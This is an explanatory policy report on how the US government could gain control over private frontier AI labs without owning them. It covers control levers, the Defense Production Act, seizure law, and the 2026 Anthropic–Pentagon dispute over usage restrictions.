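# Soft nationalization: how governments can gain control of private AI labs without owning them

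## What soft nationalization means, and how control differs from ownership

Soft nationalization is a gradual increase in a government's control over private companies through ordinary laws, contracts and investments, without the government becoming their owner. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Private investors own the labs, but governments, especially the American one, have come to treat what the labs build as a matter of national security. It therefore matters whether a government can decide what a lab does while the lab remains legally private.

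Formal nationalization, the more familiar idea, transfers a company or its assets into state ownership by a legal act, normally with compensation. It happens on a set date under a specific statute or order, and the owners can argue about the price. Soft nationalization has no such date, which is much of why people disagree about whether it is under way.

In *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expected American officials to use one policy lever after another as worries about national security grew, and to turn to formal nationalization (which they call "total nationalization") only as a last resort. They reasoned mainly that combinations of levers would probably give the government the security it wanted with much less legal and political trouble than a takeover. They said they were describing this course, not recommending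 it.

This definition is broad, though. It puts a duty to report large training runs on the same spectrum as a majority shareholding, and Cheng and Katzke expected the boundary between regulation and nationalization to blur. If every safety rule counts as partial nationalization, the term loses most of its usefulness. A more precise definition would depend on which decisions actually move from the company to the state.

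### The levers

A lever, in this sense, is one legal or commercial instrument by which a government influences what a lab does. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of them, most running from mild to drastic, in four families:

- Management and governance (three sets: oversight, management, joint projects). The government could, for example, place permanent liaisons inside the labs, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors at power plants.
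- Operational control (four sets: limits on development, customers, uses and computing power). A lab might need government approval before it starts a training run above a certain size.
- Security and containment (four sets: staff, research information, cybersecurity, and the containment of running models). Key researchers might need security clearances, which bring background checks and continued monitoring.
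- Financial ownership and control (two sets: shareholdings, and special rules on profit and tax). The government could hold a golden share, a special class of share that carries a veto over major decisions.

Only one of the thirteen sets concerns shares in the company, and the other twelve would work even if the state had invested nothing in the lab.

Cheng and Katzke call their list of levers preliminary and leave the legal feasibility of each to later work, so a lever's inclusion is not evidence that an American president could lawfully use it. The levers over staff range from security clearances, which are routine for defence contractors, to the conscription of researchers, which they call unprecedented. Some of the drastic levers do have American precedents. They cite the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 as a precedent for appointing directors and executives, and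 General Motors in 2009 as one for majority ownership.

### Control without shares, and shares without control

Lawyers and statisticians have long distinguished ownership from control. In the US rules on arms exports, eCFR's *§ 120.65 Foreign ownership and foreign control*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines foreign ownership as foreigners holding more than half of a firm's voting securities, and foreign control as foreigners being able to set its general policies or direct its daily operations. The rule on foreign investment defines control more broadly. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* describes it as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", and says it can come through board seats, a special share, a contract or "other means". Officials wrote both rules with foreign buyers in mind, but the same distinction between ownership and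 control makes sense when the home government holds the power.

National accountants regularly have to ask whether their home government controls a corporation, since they must decide which corporations belong in the public sector. The UN Statistics Division describes the test in the international system of accounts as whether the government can determine general corporate policy. The IMF adds that one can establish control without looking at who gets the financial benefit. Control and ownership have also diverged when governments privatized firms. Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, found many privatizations in which the state sold equity without giving up a proportional amount of control, sometimes by keeping a golden share.

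"General corporate policy" is still too broad a category for a frontier lab, because a government may care a great deal about some of the lab's decisions and very little about others. Control is easier to analyze as a set of separate control rights, each of which is the power to decide one matter: who may use a model, for what, what the lab trains, who works on it, when the lab releases it, and who receives the profit. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly treats nationalization as a question of custody, access, release authority and final decision rights, with seizure of the company as only the most extreme form.

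Imagine a lab called Northlight, whose founders and private investors hold every share. Congress passes no law to take it over, but over several years the government acquires the powers in the middle column below. Each is a kind of lever that Cheng and Katzke describe.

| Control right | How the state could hold it with no shares | What Northlight still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Approval of large customers, or a list of barred ones | Which of the permitted customers to pursue |
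| For what | Licences for sensitive uses; terms in government contracts | Which permitted uses to build products for |
| What the lab trains | Approval before any large training run | What to propose, and how to train it |
| Who works on it | Security clearances for key staff | Whom to hire among those who can get a clearance |
| When it releases a model | Review before release, with power to refuse | Whether to release a model that has passed |
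| Who receives the profit | A cap on investors' returns, or a special tax | How to earn the money |

With all six powers in force, Northlight has the same shareholders as before. Its founders still run it, and its investors can still sell their stock. But it can't train or release a large model unless an official agrees.

Suppose instead that the government has none of those powers but acquires a tenth of Northlight's stock, without votes, and puts it in a public wealth fund. It receives a tenth of any dividend and gains if the share price rises, but it has no say in the other five matters. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its equity. He argues that any such stake should be passive, with voting rights capped or suspended and either no board seats or seats filled by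 independent directors. He also warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may investigate it less aggressively. If he is right, a shareholding could leave the government with less control over a lab than it had before.

It is therefore hard to judge a government's control from the size of its stake without knowing the terms. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes two current proposals: non-voting public shares that would pass AI profits on to citizens, and golden shares that would let governments veto decisions when public safety is at risk. A government might need only a single golden share to get this veto, whereas the non-voting shares would provide only income.

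### A test for a de facto government project

A workable test of the claim that a lab has become a government project in all but name is to ask, for each control right, whether the company can still refuse the government's decision and what it would lose by refusing. It may lose nothing, or it may lose a contract, access to something it cannot replace, such as chips or electricity, or in the extreme case the legal right to operate. A lab is a de facto government project when it can no longer refuse the government on what it trains, who uses its models and when it releases them without ceasing to be a frontier lab.

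The test has to distinguish blocking from directing. An American drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a company that refused to comply would go out of business. Hardly anybody calls drug companies government projects, because they choose what to develop and the agency only approves or rejects it. Under the OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises, too, influence over corporate decisions through bona fide regulation would not normally count as control. Most of the powers over Northlight in the table are powers to block. The right-hand column is not empty, and if officials judged every Northlight application by published criteria, the company would look much more like a drug company than like an arm of the state.

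However, a government can also direct a lab through repeated vetoes. If officials have wide discretion and reject each training plan until the lab submits the one they want, they have chosen what it trains. So the test depends on how the state uses its powers as well as which ones it holds, and how it uses them is harder to observe from outside.

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the Pentagon) is partial evidence of how much control the government has over private labs. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from some or all defence work. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was still approaching $47 billion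 by May. The company was able to refuse and remain a frontier lab despite the penalty, so it was not a government project on that decision at that time.

Voluntary arrangements are harder to score. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which labs could submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Nothing in it was compulsory, but The Cairo Review cites reporting that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation around major launches. If they are right, a lab that refuses will face consequences, but nobody will know what they are until one does. A lab may also comply because it agrees with the government, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is acting from conviction or fear. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that Altman, the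 chief executive of OpenAI, said the government had not threatened his company into its own Pentagon deal, and that he believes elected governments should outrank private companies.

There is also the matter of who does the refusing. A company's lawyers may have run out of objections while its researchers have not. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, writes as someone who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, and imagines a government that moves from access to direction to control:

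1. The government forces the lab to hand over an existing model on its own terms. Within a quarter that model has fallen behind the frontier.
2. It obtains the newest model, which turns out to refuse some military tasks because of how the lab trained it. After a legal fight the government compels the lab to retrain those refusals away. The work takes twice as long as usual, and a few senior researchers leave.
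3. Investors start to price in political risk, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. The government guarantees its debts and takes board seats in return.

By the end of this invented story, the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier. The story assumes that key researchers are rich, mobile and principled enough to leave, which might not hold in a real emergency or if every rival lab were under the same pressure. Still, it seems right that a government can take away a company's power to refuse without getting its staff's best work. A right to control training is less useful to the state than it looks if the people who know how to train the model have gone elsewhere.

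### Four forms of centralization

The test applies to one lab at a time. Four industry structures recur in the literature for cases where a government holds control rights over several labs.

Under *several labs under state direction*, competing private labs remain, but the state holds key control rights over all of them. The Cairo Review compares this to the American defence industry, where privately owned companies employ staff with security clearances, must report to the government, and give it priority in a crisis.

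In the *single favoured company* scenario, state support and the exclusion of rivals leave one private lab far ahead. Unlike when the state directs several labs, there is no longer effective competition at the frontier, whether or not anyone planned it. jhallard describes one way this can happen, in which officials reward compliant labs with chips, electricity and data centres, punish resistant ones, and so end up picking a winner.

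A *merged national project* combines the leading labs' staff and computing power under government command. A single favoured company, by contrast, is still run by its own board and managers, even if it depends heavily on the state. The best-known version of a merged project is the "Manhattan Project for AI" that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The name refers to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Such a merger need not involve formal nationalization, because the companies could survive as contractors and keep their shareholders.

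An *allied project* is one development effort that several friendly states direct jointly. Unlike in a merged national project, no government can decide alone. This is the least developed of the four, and Cheng and Katzke only ask whether a NATO-like alliance of Western countries might form under American leadership.

### How the subject became public

Until 2026, mostly AI safety researchers, scenario writers and people in closed policy discussions debated these topics. The Anthropic dispute brought them to a wider public. At the start of March, during the dispute, Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as Futurism reported. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He added that such a project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, and Cassel,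 in *Sam Altman wonders*, quotes him as wanting a close partnership between governments and labs instead. In the same post, Cassel relays that *Fortune*'s AI editor had described the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, as a kind of "soft nationalization". By June the argument had reached elected politicians. Lichtenberg recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to take half the stock of the largest AI firms for a public fund with votes and board seats, that Trump said the government might take stakes in the labs, and that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had been warning other executives of nationalization for six months. Opponents responded within days, including the R Street Institute in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*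 (2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, and Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, then called for outright nationalization.

Much of that public argument was about who should own the labs. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested instead that the government should have the authority to block training runs and releases. This would give the state two of the most important control rights over his company and its competitors without transferring any shares. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. In the meantime, any control the government wanted had to come from its existing powers.

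## The Defense Production Act: what a president can order an AI lab to do

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, to let the president direct civilian industry toward military needs. Of existing US government powers, the DPA comes closest to letting a president give an AI lab a direct order. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, Farber (2026) describes it as a wartime law that seems meant to allow fairly heavy-handed control of the economy.

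The Act originally had seven titles, but Congress let four lapse in 1953. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three that remain. Title I covers orders to companies, Title III covers money for them, and Title VII contains general provisions, including powers to collect information and to sponsor agreements between competitors. All three depend on a definition of national defence that includes the military, energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the definition keeps expanding and that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidize industries they favour.

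### Title III: money

Title III lets the government expand the supply of something the country needs for defence by lending to companies, guaranteeing their loans, subsidizing them, buying their products and promising to buy more later. It doesn't give the president power to order anything. The president normally has to issue a written finding first, and purchases or subsidies worth more than $50 million for a single shortfall require an act of Congress. But the president can waive both conditions by determining that the shortfall would severely impair national defence, and the Congressional Research Service notes that presidents do this fairly regularly.

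On 20 April 2026, Trump issued five determinations that made Defense Production Act money available for coal, oil, natural gas, the electricity grid and large energy projects, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest recipient, as of October, was a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

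This money matters to a lab because of the terms that come with it. The government could finance a power station that a lab's data centre depends on and write conditions into the contract (it has also used Title III to buy shares in a mining company). A lab can avoid these conditions by not taking the money.

### Title VII: information, and agreements between competitors

Title VII lets the president demand information from any company when he considers it necessary to administer or enforce the Act. Anyone who refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000. The government must keep most of the information confidential.

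President Biden applied this power to AI in October 2023. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110 required companies training very large models (those using more than 10^26 computing operations) to report on the training, on how they protected the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

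The reporting duty gave Biden no say over what a lab trained or released, since a lab could report a training run to the government and then continue it. Republicans still criticized the duty as overreach (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

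The other relevant power in Title VII could affect several labs at once. Competitors who agree on how much to produce, or which of them will produce it, normally risk an antitrust case. Under section 708 of the Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between them, and a company that acts within its terms has a defence in court. The attorney general has to consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials take part in the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless they renew it.

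The Trump administration began to use this provision for munitions in mid-June 2026, after the war against Iran drew attention to American missile stocks. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes a presidential memo that delegated the power to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. *Michael Cadenazzi* (Edwards, 2026) summarizes the memo's grounds as fragile supply chains, limited production capacity and dependence on parts with long delivery times. The aim, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, is to let munitions companies collaborate in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive. For example, rival missile makers that buy rocket motors from the same supplier could tell each other and the Pentagon how many more they need and agree on who should get the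 next batch. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible, had been preparing the scheme since about September 2025. The memo does not order any company to join or produce anything.

In an earlier example from the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made agreements with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies so that they could share information.

Under a modest agreement, AI labs might only tell each other about break-ins, stolen weights and dangerous test results, with an official present. A more ambitious agreement would cover training. Suppose three labs each want to slow down until they have better safeguards, but each fears that the other two will carry on. A private agreement to slow down would look to a court a lot like a cartel that restricts output. Under section 708, the Commerce Department could call the meetings, the labs could disclose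 their planned training runs and accept a common limit on the size of those runs, and the attorney general could approve the agreement.

That would be an unusual use of a law about production, because most voluntary agreements are meant to get more of something made. But section 708 requires the president to find a possible direct threat to national defence, not a shortage, so it might suit a dangerous technology reasonably well. The bigger difficulty is that joining is voluntary. A lab that stayed out could keep training while its rivals waited, so the government would probably need another way to get it to join.

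### Title I: orders

Only Title I lets the president compel a company to do business. Under section 101 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511), he can require companies to perform defence orders before any others, and can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept such an order. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

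An order with this priority is called a rated order. Officials regularly use the priority power, which Rozenshtein describes as the Act's workhorse, for defence purchases, including software and IT services. They have much less experience with the rest of Title I. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and in the pandemic both the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers for medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea, so very few courts have had to decide what its broad wording allows.

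The statute has limits. Section 101 excludes contracts of employment, so a president can't use it to make a researcher stay at a lab. He also can't use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting that market badly enough to cause real hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition on all of Title I, but section 101(b) requires it only for market-wide control, so an order to one lab would normally not need it.

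A company's grounds for refusing a rated order come mainly from a Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13. If the company cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may also refuse if the buyer will not accept its regularly established terms of sale or payment, or if it does not supply the item or perform the service. These last two grounds would help a lab most, but Commerce can override them without going to Congress.

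Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but its executives would presumably take the threat of prison seriously.

### An imaginary order for a fifth of a lab's computing capacity

Suppose Northlight, the imaginary lab, has 100,000 AI chips. It uses 45,000 to train its next model and 50,000 to answer customers' requests, and keeps 5,000 spare. The Department of War sends it a rated order for 20 percent of its total capacity for six months.

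1. The department has to describe something Northlight sells. Northlight sells access to its models but does not rent out bare chips, so it could refuse an order for chips as a service it does not perform. The department therefore orders model access, in a volume that takes about 20,000 chips to serve.
2. Northlight has 15 working days to accept or reject an order with the ordinary rating. It can't reject the order because it is fully booked or prefers its other customers. If it needs a month to free the capacity, it has to offer that later date.
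3. The 5,000 spare chips go to the order first. The other 15,000 have to come from somewhere, and Northlight chooses where. If it takes them all from customers, they lose 30 percent of their capacity. If it takes them all from training, the training run loses a third of its chips, and a run that would have taken 90 days takes about 135.
4. Northlight rents some of its chips from a cloud company. If it needs more from that company to fill the order, it passes the rating on, and the cloud company has to put Northlight's request ahead of its own unrated customers.
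5. The department pays what a comparable customer would pay. Northlight can't charge extra because the order is inconvenient.
6. Northlight can ask Commerce for an adjustment, for example on grounds of exceptional hardship, but it has to comply while it waits for an answer. It can also go to court and argue that the order exceeds the Act. On a plain purchase of its regular product, it would probably lose.

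The displaced customers have little recourse, because section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages when it breaks a contract by complying with a DPA order. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that even informal government pressure to put military work first during the Vietnam War could excuse late deliveries of airliners.

Northlight still decides what to train and when to release it, and it still earns its usual revenue from the order. The state controls only who uses a fifth of Northlight's capacity. But the Act sets no maximum share, and an order for 80 percent would leave Northlight with 20,000 chips for everything else, including its next model. At some point, a series of lawful purchases would determine what the lab can train, even if no official had ever ruled on a training plan.

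### Three demands, from strong to weak

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised harder questions than those about capacity. In January 2026 Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic's existing contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February he told Amodei that he would invoke the DPA if Anthropic did not accept the department's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein wrote the next day that Hegseth probably meant Title I, and that whether the law allowed it depended on exactly what he ordered.

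Requiring a lab to supply the government first with the same model it offers everyone else is a well-established use of the priority power. Anthropic was not disputing this use in February.

**A model without usage restrictions.** Here the government would demand the model unchanged, but without the contract terms that limit its use. It can argue that this is the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, on different terms. Under the priority power, however, the regulation lets a company refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms. The government could have Commerce direct otherwise, or it could use the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

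Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that an unrestricted version is a different product, which it doesn't offer to anyone. That raises the question of whether the Act can force a company to supply something it doesn't normally make. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have assumed that it can. He disagrees, because he thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought that neither side had a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein judged that the breadth of the allocation language favours the government.

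That seems right as a reading of the text, though a court would be interpreting a power that presidents have hardly used. The lab's business would also matter. If the lab had already relaxed its limits for one government customer, it would find it harder to claim that it doesn't supply such a product.

In the most extreme version, the government orders the lab to retrain the model to remove its refusals. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that the Act still covers the work, because its definition of services includes the development of critical technology. But several other bodies of law count against such an order.

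The first is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording from Congress before accepting that an agency has a vast new power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine is a weaker objection to a DPA order than it was to the tariffs, because Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct companies. But that intent helps the government less the further an order moves from priority access to an existing product.

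The Apple cases are the closest precedent. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders to fill procedural gaps. A magistrate judge in New York refused because he thought the government was asking for a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. Another magistrate in California ordered Apple to help, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court settled the matter. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly grants a power to compel, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something that defeats its own product.

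A lab could also argue that an order violates the First Amendment. If its training choices are editorial choices, an order to remove them forces the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this goes. The argument would probably be easier to make about a chatbot that discusses politics with the public than about a model that sorts intercepted messages inside a military network, because sorting messages is less obviously expression.

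Even if the government won in court, it might not get the model it wants, because the researchers could still resign, as some do in jhallard's story.

The government's legal case is strongest when it asks for what a lab already sells, and weakest when it wants to change how the model behaves. This gives a lab some protection, but perhaps not much in practice. Rozenshtein expected that if Anthropic faced a formal order and the risk of criminal penalties, it would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. He also thought that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Baker makes the same point about the Act in general, arguing that officials can often get what they want through consultation because everyone knows they could use the Act. Other leading labs had reportedly already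 agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk instead, so the threat never led to a ruling on any of the three demands. Rozenshtein had found it hard to reconcile this label, which implies that the company's technology is a danger to defence, with the DPA threat, which implies that it is essential. In September 2026 experts still described the Act as untested on frontier models, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

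### Ordering a lab to stop

Phillips was reporting on a different use of the Act. Trump had said that existing law, including the DPA, let the government curb threats from AI. A president who believed that would presumably want to stop a training run or a release, but Title I is poorly suited to this.

The allocation power is the only plausible basis for stopping a training run. The president can allocate facilities as well as materials, so he might try to assign a lab's data centre, or the chips in it, to another purpose and leave nothing for the run. If he did this across the whole industry, he would probably be controlling the general distribution of chips, and would have to find that they were scarce and needed for defence. If his real reason was that the model might be dangerous, that finding would be a pretext, and the labs' lawyers would challenge it on that ground.

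The president could act against a single lab without the finding, but he would still need to explain how leaving chips idle promotes the national defence. A court might accept that preventing an AI-enabled attack is national defence, because the definition is so broad. It might also ask why Congress would have put a presidential veto over dangerous technology in a law about production. The authority Amodei proposed in November 2026, to block training runs and releases, would be much more secure if Congress passed it as a new statute.

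### Why seizure is harder

The president might instead want the model itself on government computers, where government staff could retrain it. A lab that doesn't sell its weights could refuse a rated order for them because it doesn't supply that item, and if the president took them anyway, he would be requisitioning property.

Title II of the original 1950 Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment, supplies and other property for national defence, in return for compensation. It lapsed on 30 June 1953, and Congress has not restored it.

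A president could try to act without a statute, as Harry Truman did. On 8 April 1952, hours before steelworkers were due to strike, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. He argued that the army in Korea needed steel and that the Constitution gave him enough power to act. Title II was still in force then, but his government considered its procedure too slow. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither had given it to Truman.

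Lawyers today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies to settle labour disputes in 1947 and had decided against it. A lab could argue that a president who seized it would be in the same position, because Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property for defence and then let it lapse.

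That argument isn't conclusive. A few narrower seizure laws survive, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. But it covers articles and materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme, and a general-purpose model with many millions of civilian users doesn't easily fit that category. A president might also get Congress to pass a new law quickly in a real emergency.

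Even if a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market value, for private property it takes for public use. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court held that the government's wartime takeover of a coal mine was a taking, and made the government cover losses from the period when it was in charge. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court accepted that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. The government might therefore owe compensation for copying a lab's weights even if it left the lab with the original. Nobody knows how a court would value that copy. The court might award little if the lab could go on selling the model as before, or most of the company's value if the copy leaked.

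The lab's customers would have a weaker claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel asked for compensation. The Supreme Court refused because the government had prevented the contract from being carried out but had not taken it.

Under a rated order, by contrast, the government pays the lab's normal price and needs no new law. Officials therefore have a good reason to build up control through purchases and threats instead of taking ownership.

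### The law in December 2026

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has reauthorized parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, and the latest long extension was due to end on 30 September 2026. At the start of that month, Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended several expiring powers, including those for defence production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Phillips says the new expiry date is in December, and the stopgap's funding ends on 11 December. In early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap to last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). It was not yet clear whether they would extend the DPA along with the funding.

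The Congressional Research Service counts at least two earlier lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in October and November 2025. During another lapse, the president would lose the powers in Title I and Title III, including the power to issue new rated orders under the Act. He would keep section 708, because Congress exempted voluntary agreements from the expiry date.

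A House bill, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the Act until 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in the spring. The bill would remove the words "or appropriate" from the president's Title I powers, so that an order would have to be necessary for national defence. It would raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order to $100,000. It would also add a condition to the scarcity finding, allowing the president to control the general distribution of a material only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. That control would end after a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

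The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency condition as a limit on all of Title I, but the bill places it in section 101(b), which covers only market-wide control. An order to one lab would normally not need a declared emergency, so the condition would probably not have protected Anthropic in February. It would matter if a president tried to control the distribution of chips across the whole industry. Even then it would not be hard to meet, because the president declares national emergencies himself, and Trump's energy determinations in April already rested on one. The bill would at least require him to name the emergency in public, which would give a court and Congress something specific to examine.

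Under another clause, agencies that use Title I could waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If those regulations include 15 C.F.R. 700.13, an agency that wanted a model quickly could set aside a lab's right to insist on its usual terms without asking Commerce.

In June the bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson, a Republican from Ohio, proposed adding its text to the annual defence bill (Davidson, 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but it is unclear whether Davidson's text was in it. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from 17 November, reports that the Senate had not taken up its own version since a procedural vote failed in July, and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. So the 1950 Act remains in force with its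 old, looser conditions. If Congress passes neither H.R. 7688 nor a defence bill that contains it before 3 January 2027, the proposal expires with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it under Democratic majorities in both chambers.

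## Defence contracts and the power to exclude a supplier

In the summer of 2025 the Department of War made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading American labs: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Such contracts give the government some control over a lab while Congress argues about the DPA, because they need only the lab's agreement and no new law. If a supplier won't agree to the department's terms, the department can exclude it from defence work, as it did to Anthropic in March 2026.

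### What the department controls once it has the model

Much of what outsiders know about these deals comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the department uses Anthropic's model, Claude.

Anthropic guards against misuse of the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs monitoring software that can sometimes step in when a user seems to be doing harm, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. National security agencies have had a custom version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, with weaker protections. Its monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Its usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 it allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence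 and carry out offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The contract was Anthropic's only means of enforcing those two prohibitions. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of the department's main contractors, the company can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

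Suppose Northlight's model runs on a classified network under a contract like this, and an officer asks it to combine the phone location records of a million Americans, which the contract forbids.

1. Northlight doesn't see the request, so it can't object in time.
2. The model does the work or declines, depending on how Northlight trained it. The contract makes no difference at this point.
3. If the model declines, the department can ask for a version that complies. Northlight would have to agree to train one.
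4. If the model does the work, Northlight finds out only if somebody tells it. It could then sue or refuse to renew the contract, but it couldn't remove the model from the network.

On a classified network, then, a lab has more influence over its model through training than through its terms of use.

### What "any lawful use" means

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. Under this clause a lab can't prohibit any use that the law permits. This moves the decision about lawful but controversial uses from the lab to the department, without changing which uses are legal.

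How much power this transfers depends on how much the law already restrains the department. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and the secretary can rewrite it. On surveillance, agencies have bought commercial data about Americans, including location records, without a warrant. Human analysts can review only some of this data, but an AI model could review all of it and build a profile of everyone. Anthropic told the department that lawmakers had not written existing law with this in mind.

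The department answered that the law and elected officials should settle such questions, not a supplier. This argument is good in principle, since Anthropic is unelected, but it is less reassuring when the officials who interpret the law also want to use the model.

### From negotiation to ban

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

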